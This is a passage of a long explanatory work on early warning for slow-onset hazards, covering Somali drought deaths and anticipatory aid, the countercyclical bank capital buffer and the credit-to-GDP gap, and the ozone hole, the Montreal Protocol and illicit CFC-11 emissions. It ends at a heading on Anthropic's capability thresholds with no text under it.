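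Fewer people died in the later droughts, and the difference is probably too large to be due only to differences in method. The lowest estimate for 2010–12 is higher than the top of either later range in the table, even though the later estimates cover the whole country for 30 months and the 2010–12 estimates cover only the south and centre for 19 months. The ranges overlap under more pessimistic assumptions about normal death rates, but most of the evidence suggests that the later droughts killed fewer people.

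Donors may deserve some of the credit, but food also remained much more affordable in 2017. A day's wage then bought more than 20,000 kilocalories of grain in most places. In 2010–11 that amount had fallen below 10,000 in most regions, and deaths rose steeply below that level. Warsame and colleagues found no consistent link between purchasing power and death rates in the later drought, but that may be because purchasing power changed so little.

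Wages had bought as little food in 2008 as in 2010–11, though, without causing a famine. Aid to southern and central Somalia was about twice as high in 2008 as in 2011. This is consistent with Checchi and Robinson's model, in which low purchasing power and the absence of food aid together raised the death rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Comparing two years can't settle the matter, but it suggests that aid makes the most difference when people can no longer afford food.

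Access to aid had also improved. Al-Shabaab lost most of the main towns in 2011 and 2012, so in later droughts people could walk to a city and find help. Heavy rain in 2018 and better rains than forecasters had expected in spring 2023 also helped end those droughts.

Comparing 2017 with 2022 gives a rough test of whether early funding saves lives. Donors responded faster in 2017, but the estimated death tolls are about the same. The 2022 drought lasted longer and struck a population that had grown by nearly three million, so similar tolls might mean that the 2022 response was better than it looked. Ouchtar and colleagues conclude that better data, coordination and timing have not been enough to reduce deaths. The margins of error are so wide that they could hide even a large benefit from acting early.

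These droughts also show how hard it is to grade a famine forecast. Analysts projected famines after 2011, but conditions never met the famine criteria, so the forecasts would count as false alarms on a simple scorecard. Aid probably helped prevent famine, and the forecasts were probably also somewhat too pessimistic.

### Agreeing on the payment in advance

Bailey recommended that donors tie some of their money to triggers agreed in advance, so that no official has to take a personal risk by paying early. Aid agencies call this anticipatory action. Before the danger appears, they choose a forecast threshold, set money aside and decide what to spend it on.

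The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, which governments pay into in advance, ran one of its earliest forecast-based schemes on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in 2020. Agencies would start preparing if a forecast up to ten days ahead gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. The fund would pay if Bangladesh's flood service then forecast, five days ahead, that the river would rise 85 centimetres above the official danger level.

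The ten-day flood forecast passed its threshold on 4 July, and the agencies began preparing. The five-day forecast passed its threshold on 11 July, and the fund released $5.2 million that day. Within days the World Food Programme had sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households by mobile phone. Other UN agencies handed out animal feed, waterproof storage drums and hygiene kits. The flood that followed was one of the worst in decades.

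Ashley Pople and colleagues later surveyed households by phone, comparing those that had received the cash with similar ones that had missed out for administrative reasons. Families with the cash were about a third less likely to have gone a whole day without food during the flood. Three months later they were still eating somewhat better and had borrowed less on bad terms. The effects were mostly modest, as would be expected from a $53 payment. The study was not a randomised trial, and because the comparison families received nothing, it mainly shows that cash helps in a flood and doesn't isolate the benefit of paying it early.

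A randomised trial in north-east Nigeria tested the timing more directly by giving the same cash to some farming households before a flood and to others after it. Those who got it early took more precautions and invested more in their farms. In Mongolia, Clemens Gros and colleagues studied herders who received cash and veterinary supplies in anticipation of a harsh winter. The help reduced losses of some kinds of animals but not others.

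The disaster did arrive in all three cases, so these studies cannot show how much money false alarms waste. Bailey cites a rough estimate from a 2012 study for the British government. In the Wajir district of Kenya, it put the cost of a late response to one drought at $257 million and the cost of early action at $85 million. If early action makes the late response unnecessary, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of a drought is above 85/257, or 33 per cent. Donors could then afford two false alarms for every real drought. In southern Ethiopia, where the costs were $1,614 million and $209 million, the break-even chance is 13 per cent and they could afford six. (Bailey puts the numbers at three and eight, which leaves out the cost of acting on the warning that proves correct.)

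These cost estimates come from a model, and early action may not remove the need for emergency aid. Somalia still needed a very large response in 2017 even though donors had acted early. But waiting for certainty would be cheaper only if the estimates were badly wrong.

A formula can also miss a disaster. Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays out according to a rainfall model. In 2016 a drought left more than six million Malawians short of food, but the model estimated that very few people were affected, and the insurer at first paid nothing. The model was based on a slower-maturing maize than most farmers grew. After a review, the insurer paid about $8 million, but the money did not arrive until early 2017.

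Slow droughts are harder to fit into such schemes than floods, because no single reading marks when a bad season becomes a disaster. The UN fund's first scheme, in Somalia in 2020, used the IPC's projections as its signal and released $15 million. The money came quickly by the usual standards, but it was less than 2 per cent of what donors spent on the 2017 emergency. Officials still have to decide whether to release most emergency money.

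### The shutdown of FEWS NET

In December 2024 FEWS NET withdrew a famine warning for northern Gaza after the American ambassador to Israel criticized its population figures. A month later the new American administration froze foreign aid and ordered the network to stop work. Its website went offline, and for several months the IPC's working groups worked without one of their main sources of analysis.

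By the time the network resumed publishing later in 2025, the US government had closed USAID, the aid agency that used to fund it. The disclaimer on FEWS NET's website now names the State Department instead, so the network still depends on the government that shut it down.

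## Credit booms and the bank capital buffer

Private debt grew for years before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and official statistics recorded it every quarter. In Britain, lending to households and companies rose from 103 per cent of GDP in early 1999 to 150 per cent in the third quarter of 2007, when the crisis began there (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer*, 2010). In most quarters the ratio rose by less than two percentage points.

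Other indicators looked good. Inflation was low and output grew steadily, so central banks had little reason to raise interest rates. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel-based bank for central banks, thought this was part of the danger. In *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, Borio and Lowe (2002) argued that debts and asset prices could build up even when economic conditions were benign. Borio and White (2004) made a similar case in *Whither monetary and financial stability?* They had first presented it to central bankers at the annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2003.

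Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave a different reason to worry at the same conference two years later. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), he looked at how investment managers were paid. They earned more if they beat their rivals, which tempted them to take risks that rarely go wrong but are disastrous when they do. For instance, a manager who guarantees other people's debts collects a premium every year and looks skilful until somebody defaults. Managers also had a reason to copy one another, because failing along with everyone else doesn't make a manager look especially incompetent. Rajan thought the result might be a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

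The reception was cool. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, after the Fed's chairman. This was the belief that, in a stable economy, private interest and new technology would generally make people better off.

Kohn is easy to judge unfairly. Rajan admitted that nobody would know whether the worries were serious until something tested the system, and Borio had written in a follow-up article in December 2002 that the timing of crises was unpredictable. A central bank that acted on the Jackson Hole warning of 2003 would have restrained lending for about four years before anything visibly went wrong.

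### Checking banks one at a time

Bank supervisors had the power to demand more caution, but they mostly asked whether each bank was sound. White (2004), in *Making macroprudential concerns operational*, described them as largely lawyers and accountants, used to judging single institutions. ("Macroprudential" means concerned with the safety of the whole financial system.)

White's example of a risk that inspectors could miss was Mexico in 1994. Its banks borrowed and lent in dollars, so a fall in the peso seemed unlikely to hurt them. But many of the companies they lent to earned pesos. When the peso collapsed, these companies could not repay, and their defaults threatened the whole banking system. An inspector who checked whether a bank's dollar debts matched its dollar loans would have found nothing wrong.

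Banks also tend to lend to the same kinds of borrower during a boom, which exposes them all to the same shock. Many large banks ran stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden loss, but these rarely allowed for other banks being in trouble and reacting the same way at the same time. The banks' own credit ratings were little help either, because they tended to improve in good times, when few borrowers had recently defaulted.

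White also worried that each agency might recognise the problem but think that another should deal with it. A supervisor who saw healthy banks and overstretched households could reasonably say that households were somebody else's responsibility. Acting would also mean telling profitable businesses to stop, on uncertain evidence, while their lobbyists argued that this time was different. White expected a "bias to inaction". He suggested that officials concentrate on avoiding the worst outcomes, which would make uncertainty a reason to act.

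White wanted banks to build up capital during booms. Spain already had such a scheme, which made banks set aside more for future losses as their lending grew. Spain's banks still needed a European rescue in 2012, so a buffer can be built up at the right time and still be much too small.

### The buffer and its formula

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners stand to lose before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum level of capital as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

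The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra capital requirement for banks that national authorities raise during credit booms and lower in times of stress. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international banking rules, designed it in 2010. Authorities normally set it between zero and 2.5 per cent. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise the capital, but cuts take effect at once. The main aim is to let banks absorb losses and keep lending in a crisis. The Committee treats any dampening of the boom as a side benefit.

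The Committee also published a guide for setting the buffer, based on the credit-to-GDP gap:

gap = (credit / GDP × 100) − trend

Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, whether from banks or anyone else. The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which finds the series g that minimises

Σ(y(t) − g(t))² + λ × Σ[(g(t) − g(t−1)) − (g(t−1) − g(t−2))]²

where y is the actual credit-to-GDP ratio. The first sum grows when the trend strays from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. If λ is zero, the trend simply copies the data, and if λ is enormous, the trend is a straight line. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 to study business cycles in quarterly data. The Committee chose 400,000, because credit cycles last much longer. It uses a one-sided filter, which calculates each quarter's trend only from data up to that quarter, as an official at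 the time would have had to do.

The guide gives no buffer when the gap is below 2 percentage points and the full 2.5 per cent when it is above 10. Between them the buffer rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 1.25 per cent. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets in that country would need another £1.25 billion of capital. The guide gives these results for Britain before the crisis.

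| Quarter | Credit, % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 Q1 | 102.8 | 110.1 | −7.3 | 0 |
| 2002 Q1 | 114.3 | 116.0 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5 |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5 |

The first signal comes three years before the crisis. But if banks were given a year's notice, they might not have had to hold the full buffer until the quarter the crisis began. Credit and GDP figures also arrive months late, so the real lead time would have been shorter.

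### How well the gap predicted crises

Borio and Lowe tested the idea on 34 countries and 38 banking crises between 1970 and 1999. A gap of more than 4 points signalled 79 per cent of the crises at a one-year horizon and gave a false signal about 18 per cent of the time. Annual credit growth was a much worse indicator. A threshold of 8 per cent signalled 74 per cent of the crises but gave roughly twice as many false signals. The gap does better because, like a cumulative sum chart, it adds up several years of moderately fast growth.

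Crises are rare, so most of the signals were still false, as with the alarms about doctors. If all 34 countries had usable data for all 30 years, there were about 980 country-years in which no crisis began. The gap would have given a false signal in about 177 of them, or nearly six for each of the 30 crises it caught. Some of these signals were early, and the number of false signals falls by about a fifth if a signal counts as correct when a crisis follows within three years.

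When Borio and Lowe also required share prices to be more than 40 per cent above their trend, false signals fell below 5 per cent, but the indicator missed more of the crises. For a capital buffer, the noisier indicator is probably the better choice. After a false alarm, banks earn somewhat less and perhaps make fewer loans, but they still have the capital if a crisis comes later.

The Basel Committee's results look even better, but a good fit was to be expected because the Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 points after looking at these same crises. In all nine of the most severe crises it examined, the gap averaged more than 2 points three years beforehand, and in eight of them it averaged more than 10 in the final year. The exception was Japan, where the gap had been about 12 but fell to 2.5 in the year before the crisis, which the Committee dates to 1992. Anyone applying the formula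 mechanically there would have removed nearly all of the buffer just before banks needed it.

The gap was a poor warning signal when banks' losses came from abroad. It averaged minus 11 in Germany and 1 in Switzerland in the year before the 2007 crisis, in which both countries' banks lost money on foreign loans and securities. The rules partly allow for this by basing each bank's buffer on where its borrowers are, so a German bank lending in the United States must apply the American buffer rate to those loans.

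Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, estimated that if the guide had existed earlier, banks in the European Union would have built up almost €290 billion of extra capital by the end of 2006. Governments later spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions. Döme and Sigmund call their figure an upper bound, because it assumes that banks would have met the requirement entirely with new capital. The extra capital also would not all have been in the countries where governments spent the money. Capital in Spanish banks, for example, would not have covered losses in Germany, where the guide would have produced no domestic buffer.

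### A trend that follows the boom

The trend in the British table is a moving baseline. Between early 1999 and the third quarter of 2007, the ratio of credit to GDP rose by 47 percentage points, but the trend rose by 26, so more than half of the increase did not appear in the gap.

The trend rose by about 1.4 points in the first year and 5.6 in the last. If it had kept to its original pace, the gap would have passed 2 points in the second quarter of 2003 and 10 in the third quarter of 2005. The filter still detected the British boom, but it delayed both crossings by about a year. With that extra year, banks could have had the full buffer in place well before the crisis.

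A decent argument for letting the trend move is that some growth in credit is lasting and harmless, as when more people become able to get a mortgage. A fixed baseline would eventually treat that growth as a permanent emergency. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics, accepts that many of their points have merit but maintains that the gap is a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. The economist James Hamilton has argued that the filter creates patterns that are not in the data. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman tested his proposed replacement and found that it did not work better.

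The larger problem may come after a bust. The boom leaves a high trend behind, so when credit shrinks, the gap becomes very negative and stays there. In Döme and Sigmund's European data for 2015 to 2023, the median gap was about minus 17 points. In a country with that gap, credit would have to rise 19 points more than the trend before the guide indicated any buffer, and a new boom could be well advanced by then.

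The formula is also a poor guide to when to lower the buffer. Britain's gap was largest in early 2009, partly because GDP was shrinking, so applying the formula literally would have kept the full buffer in place in the middle of the crisis. The Committee therefore tells authorities to use judgement and to release the buffer promptly when stress appears.

### What authorities did with the guide

The Committee left increases in the buffer to the authorities' judgement too. Authorities must calculate and publish the guide, but it "does not need to play a dominant role" in their decisions. Canada's default rule for cod is also a formula, but it is meant to set the catch, whereas the guide is only a starting point for discussion.

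In practice, the guide hardly affected the buffers that authorities set. Döme and Sigmund compared it with actual decisions in 29 European countries from 2015 to 2023. If authorities had followed the guide, a one-point increase in its recommended buffer would have gone with an increase of about one point in the actual buffer. The estimated effect was minus 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a looser model, using the gap and the credit ratio directly, explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in buffers. Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, found much the same and called it a puzzle.

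Many people concluded that White's bias to inaction survived the reform. Lagaria (2021) says in *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union* that member states were generally biased towards inaction before the pandemic. Germany did not decide on a buffer until 2019, and then chose 0.25 per cent. In the United States, the Federal Reserve has not raised its buffer above zero since finalising the policy in 2016, according to American Banker's *The time has come to admit the countercyclical capital buffer can't work*.

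The evidence for bias is weaker than it sounds. The gaps were so negative that the guide usually gave a buffer of zero as well, and Döme and Sigmund note that other indicators showed no excessive credit growth between 2015 and 2019 either. Over their whole period the average buffer was 0.30 per cent, against 0.16 per cent under the guide, so authorities as a group set higher buffers than the formula did, but in different countries and at different times. An authority that does nothing when there is no boom may be right, and Europe has not had another boom like that of the 2000s to test whether authorities would act in one.

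Döme and Sigmund found that buffers were about 0.4 points higher where banks did not help pay for their own supervision, which might mean that supervisors go easier on banks that fund them. The result is only marginally significant and the countries differ in many other ways, so it warrants investigation but is not strong enough to rely on.

### The release of 2020

Authorities first used the buffer widely in March 2020, in response to Covid-19 rather than a credit boom. As economies shut down, European authorities cut or abolished their buffers. Sweden went from 2.5 per cent to zero, Norway from 2.5 to 1 and Britain from 1 to zero. Germany cancelled its 0.25 per cent buffer before it took effect.

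Most countries had little or nothing to release. Mack (2021) judged that most of the EU had built up these buffers inadequately, although banks were better capitalised than before 2008. The rules also allowed banks to use other capital buffers, but these do little to sustain lending if banks won't use them. The ECB (2023) found signs that banks were unwilling to dip into buffers that authorities had not formally released, perhaps because they feared how supervisors and investors would react.

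### A buffer for normal times

The pandemic strengthened the case for a positive neutral buffer, a simpler approach that a few countries had already adopted. Banks hold some releasable capital, often around 1 per cent, even when the authorities see no unusual risk, so nobody has to recognise a boom first. The capital is also available for shocks that no credit indicator could predict, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gives as a reason authorities have found the buffer helpful. The Committee does not require its members to adopt the approach.

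This choice predicts actual buffers far better than the credit gap. Countries with the policy set buffers about one percentage point higher than the others, and adding the policy to Döme and Sigmund's model raised the share of variation explained to about 44 per cent. This is partly true by definition, since these countries had committed to a buffer above zero, but it shows that they kept the commitment.

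A permanent buffer requires banks to hold the capital every year, and if this makes loans more expensive, borrowers pay more even in quiet years. Someone must still decide when to release the buffer and when to rebuild it. It also does little about a boom, because the requirement stays the same while debts grow. White (2020) made this criticism of the reforms more broadly in *International Financial Regulation*, arguing that they had concentrated on stopping banks from making downturns worse and paid too little attention to the debt that built up beforehand.

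By early 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area had adopted the positive neutral approach, according to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*. Authorities using it did not expect to require a larger buffer at the peak of a boom than they otherwise would have, so the main change is that banks start building the buffer sooner. The Philippines adopted a positive neutral rate in May 2026, according to Inquirer's *BSP to finally enforce tighter capital buffer rules on banks*.

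Several European countries now hold buffers that the gap alone would not justify. Bulgaria is keeping its rate at 2 per cent for the last quarter of 2026 although credit is lower than usual relative to GDP, according to BTA's *Bulgaria's Central Bank Keeps Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate for Banks at 2%*. The ECB's *Macroprudential measures* lists an increase to 1.25 per cent in Lithuania from August 2027. The Czech central bank will raise its rate to 1.5 per cent in July 2027. It cited strong lending, rising debt and house prices, according to Jyotsna V's *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*. Czech officials are therefore still trying to spot booms, but the buffer will give banks some protection if officials miss one.

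## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of governments responding to a slow hazard in time. It limits chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where this form of oxygen absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments signed the treaty before anyone could identify a person harmed by the thinning ozone, whereas banks got their capital buffer only after a crisis.

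The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs are so stable that almost nothing near the ground destroys them. They drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which then attacks ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

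ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also stay in the air for 50 years or more, so the damage would continue for decades after production stopped.

The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. Then the worry faded, partly because the predicted loss shrank. The US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual loss of 16.5 per cent in its 1979 estimate, then lowered this to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, and world CFC production started growing again.

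### Looking in the wrong place

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that the models predicted ozone would decline first about 40 kilometres up, and that the global total would fall by only about 1 per cent a decade. Ozone varies so much naturally that scientists did not expect to detect this decline for at least ten years. Many of the models covered only one latitude, 30 degrees north, but people often took their results as global estimates.

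The large loss was in the Antarctic spring. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at its Halley station since 1956, but much of the data was still on handwritten sheets when the physicist Jonathan Shanklin joined in 1977. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* recounts that Shanklin compared a recent year with older readings for an open day, expecting to show the public that nothing had changed. But ozone had fallen, and the rest of the backlog showed that the drop was not limited to that year. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades.

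In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the ozone loss in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic unusually sensitive to chlorine. The decline had begun around 1975, about ten years before it was reported. Joseph Farman had seen slight downward trends in the 1970s but took them for noise because the British Antarctic Survey's two stations disagreed (American Institute of Physics' *Joseph Farman* (1999)), which was reasonable at the time.

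Scientists would have taken much longer to notice the hole if they had looked only at a global average. Satellites later showed that it covered about 20 million square kilometres, or 4 per cent of the Earth's surface. Losing a third of the ozone over that area lowers the world total by about 1.3 per cent, and if the loss lasts two months, the yearly average falls by 0.2 per cent. As with the excess deaths among Shipman's patients, the loss was obvious only to someone who grouped the figures in the right way.

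### The readings NASA flagged

According to a popular story, NASA's satellite would have found the ozone hole first if its software had not thrown away the low readings. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace the story and got an answer from Richard McPeters, who ran NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software never deleted data but flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possible errors. (A normal reading is around 300 units, equal to a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure.) He said the myth began when a colleague who did not work on the processing gave a wrong answer on television.

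The software flagged low values because it could not reliably interpret anything far outside the range of 200 to 650 units. It calculated ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered that range.

The team was about nine months behind in processing data, so it did not see the October 1983 readings until the middle of 1984. It noticed the jump in flags at once and first suspected the satellite, which was long past its design life of one year. The team then checked the satellite's readings against those from the South Pole station, which reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The South Pole figures were wrong because someone had taken the measurements at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet. Halley's figures would have shown which was right, but the British did not send them to the world archive.

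Better South Pole data arrived in October 1984 and matched the satellite measurements. In December the team submitted a summary of its results to a conference the following August, and the British paper came out in between.

The two groups had nearly made contact much earlier. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units at Halley. The letter went to a centre that launched balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there forwarded it to the satellite team. Forwarding it would not have helped immediately, because the team had not yet processed that spring's data.

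Most of this account comes from NASA scientists, who have a reputation to defend. Farman was more critical in an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017), saying that the software was flagging something like 70 per cent of the October data "but no-one was looking at it". The conference summary, which Schmidt later posted, supports NASA's claim to have found the low values independently. Schmidt seems right to blame poor communication between separate groups of researchers more than the software.

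The flags and the faulty check delayed NASA by less than a year. The satellite's late launch, in October 1978, was a bigger handicap. The decline had already begun, so the satellite's record had no normal years as a baseline. Halley's record began more than twenty years earlier. But the satellite data showed that the loss covered a continent, which measurements from a single station could not show.

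### Signing before the cause was known

In March 1985, two months before the British paper, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. When negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists still had three explanations for the hole: chlorine, the solar cycle, and winds that carried ozone-poor air up from below. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986) had proposed that chlorine could do so much damage through reactions on the surface of icy polar clouds. Research aircraft flew into the hole that month and found strong evidence for chlorine, but NASA announced the results two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

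It is hard to say how much the hole influenced the treaty. UKRI, the British funding body that includes the Antarctic Survey, says the discovery led directly to the treaty, and cites an estimate by Deloitte that it would otherwise have come five to ten years later. Bhartia and McPeters write that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing, but greatly helped governments and the public to accept the phase-out afterwards. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, also played down its role in the talks. Diplomats had certainly seen the pictures in the newspapers, so it is hard to believe the hole had no influence, but its larger effect was probably on the much deeper cuts agreed in 1990 and 1992.

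### How governments tightened the treaty

The first cuts were a compromise between the United States, which had wanted to eliminate nearly all CFCs, and the European Community, which preferred something close to a freeze. Rich countries would hold consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. This was too little, since stopping the build-up of CFCs in the air would have required a cut of roughly 85 per cent.

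The limits apply to a total for each group of chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6. Because only the total is limited, a country can start with whichever use is cheapest to replace.

The negotiators expected to revise the treaty's limits. It requires governments to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. For example, the NOAA timetable for the 2026 science assessment had second drafts due on 31 January and the final report due on 31 December. A scheduled review is weaker than a trigger that changes the controls automatically, because governments still have to decide how to respond to the findings. But they have to reconsider the controls on a fixed schedule, whether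 or not the ozone layer is in the news.

The Montreal Protocol's limits are also unusually easy to change. Most treaties bind a country to a change only if the country ratifies it, which can take years. Under the protocol, governments can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every member six months after formal notice. They try to reach consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds vote that must include majorities of both rich and poorer countries. In 1990 they moved from halving CFCs to eliminating them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer but warm the climate.

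The treaty's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later, they also could not export CFCs to non-members or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose customers and suppliers.

Poorer countries got a ten-year delay, but China and India joined only after governments agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. Members still pay into the fund, and in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million in unspent money carried over (Ozone Secretariat).

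### The CFC-11 test

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses. Governments report their own production, and their reports showed almost none of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so emissions should have declined slowly as the remaining gas escaped.

Scientists can check this from the air, because CFC-11 has no natural source:

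emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount in the air / lifetime

The air held about 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the early 2010s. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years in the atmosphere, so sunlight destroys about 108,000 tonnes a year. If the amount in the air falls by only 54,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must be replacing the other 54,000.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (May 2018) that the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast afterwards. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, with an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes either way.

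A change in the winds could have produced part of the same signal. If the winds carried less CFC-11 to the height where sunlight destroys it, and destruction fell by 12 per cent, the formula would show 13,000 tonnes of emissions that did not exist. So Montzka and colleagues also compared CFC-11 concentrations in the two hemispheres. New emissions should widen the gap between north and south, because most industry is in the north and air takes about a year to mix across the equator. The gap had grown by 50 per cent. Air reaching Hawaii also carried CFC-11 together with other pollutants from eastern Asia. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

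Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheap. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the rise to eastern China, using frequent measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* estimated that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, because much of the world has no monitoring stations close enough.

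Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that the global total had dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to its level before the rise. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2017 level.

Detecting the rise in CFC-11 emissions and publishing the finding had taken about five years, and emissions took roughly another year to fall. The publicity may not fully explain the fall. Emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China began to decline a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that illegal production was already falling in 2017 or 2018. Some of the gas is still trapped in new foam and will leak out over decades. But without the air measurements, governments would have had only the production reports, which showed nothing wrong.

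### An easy case?

The CFC industry was small and concentrated, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's supply. Shanklin told UKRI that politicians acted fast because they could look at a picture of the hole, alternatives to CFCs existed, and the word "cancer" made ozone loss a public health issue. The costs were also low for the United States, which pushed hardest for the treaty. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites an American government estimate that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3 trillion. The benefits to the United States would have exceeded its costs even if it had acted alone.

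These advantages make Montreal a poor guide to how hard it would be to restrict something more profitable, with more producers. The availability of substitutes was less of an advantage than it looks, though, because some of them existed as a result of the treaty. CFCs were easy to replace in sprays but not in refrigeration or electronics cleaning, and DuPont resumed its research on alternatives in 1986, when regulation began to look likely again. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the technology panels sped up the phase-out by bringing together industry engineers who could work out how soon each use could end.

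Ozone depletion was fast for a slow-onset hazard. In *Blindsided by Change*, Olson and Rejeski (2017) put it among the threats that emerged fairly rapidly, unlike climate change or soil erosion. Spring ozone at Halley fell by about 30 per cent in a decade, or 3.5 per cent a year, roughly twice the rate at which the Aral Sea lost its surface. It still counts as slow-onset because Solomon and colleagues describe the decline as smooth. But the loss became obvious within one scientist's career, so people had little time to start treating a thin ozone layer as normal.

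### Recovery and the monitoring network

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if policies stay in place (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). So even a response that most people call timely leaves a hole over Antarctica for most of a century. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports newer research suggesting that space debris and emissions from CFC-like chemicals used as industrial ingredients could delay recovery by up to a decade. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of December, but in November American government scientists still expected recovery later this century (NOAA, 2026).

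The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a bad guide to the long-term trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The 2026 hole was large because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica kept the air inside it cold. NOAA quotes an estimate that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained the same level of ozone-destroying chemicals as in 2000.

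Telling such weather from a real change takes long records, which are becoming harder to keep. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing as the monitoring network shrinks. As happened with CFC-11, the air also contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. At their November meeting, governments asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. They also discussed new stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision.

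## Anthropic's capability thresholds and the speed-up of AI research

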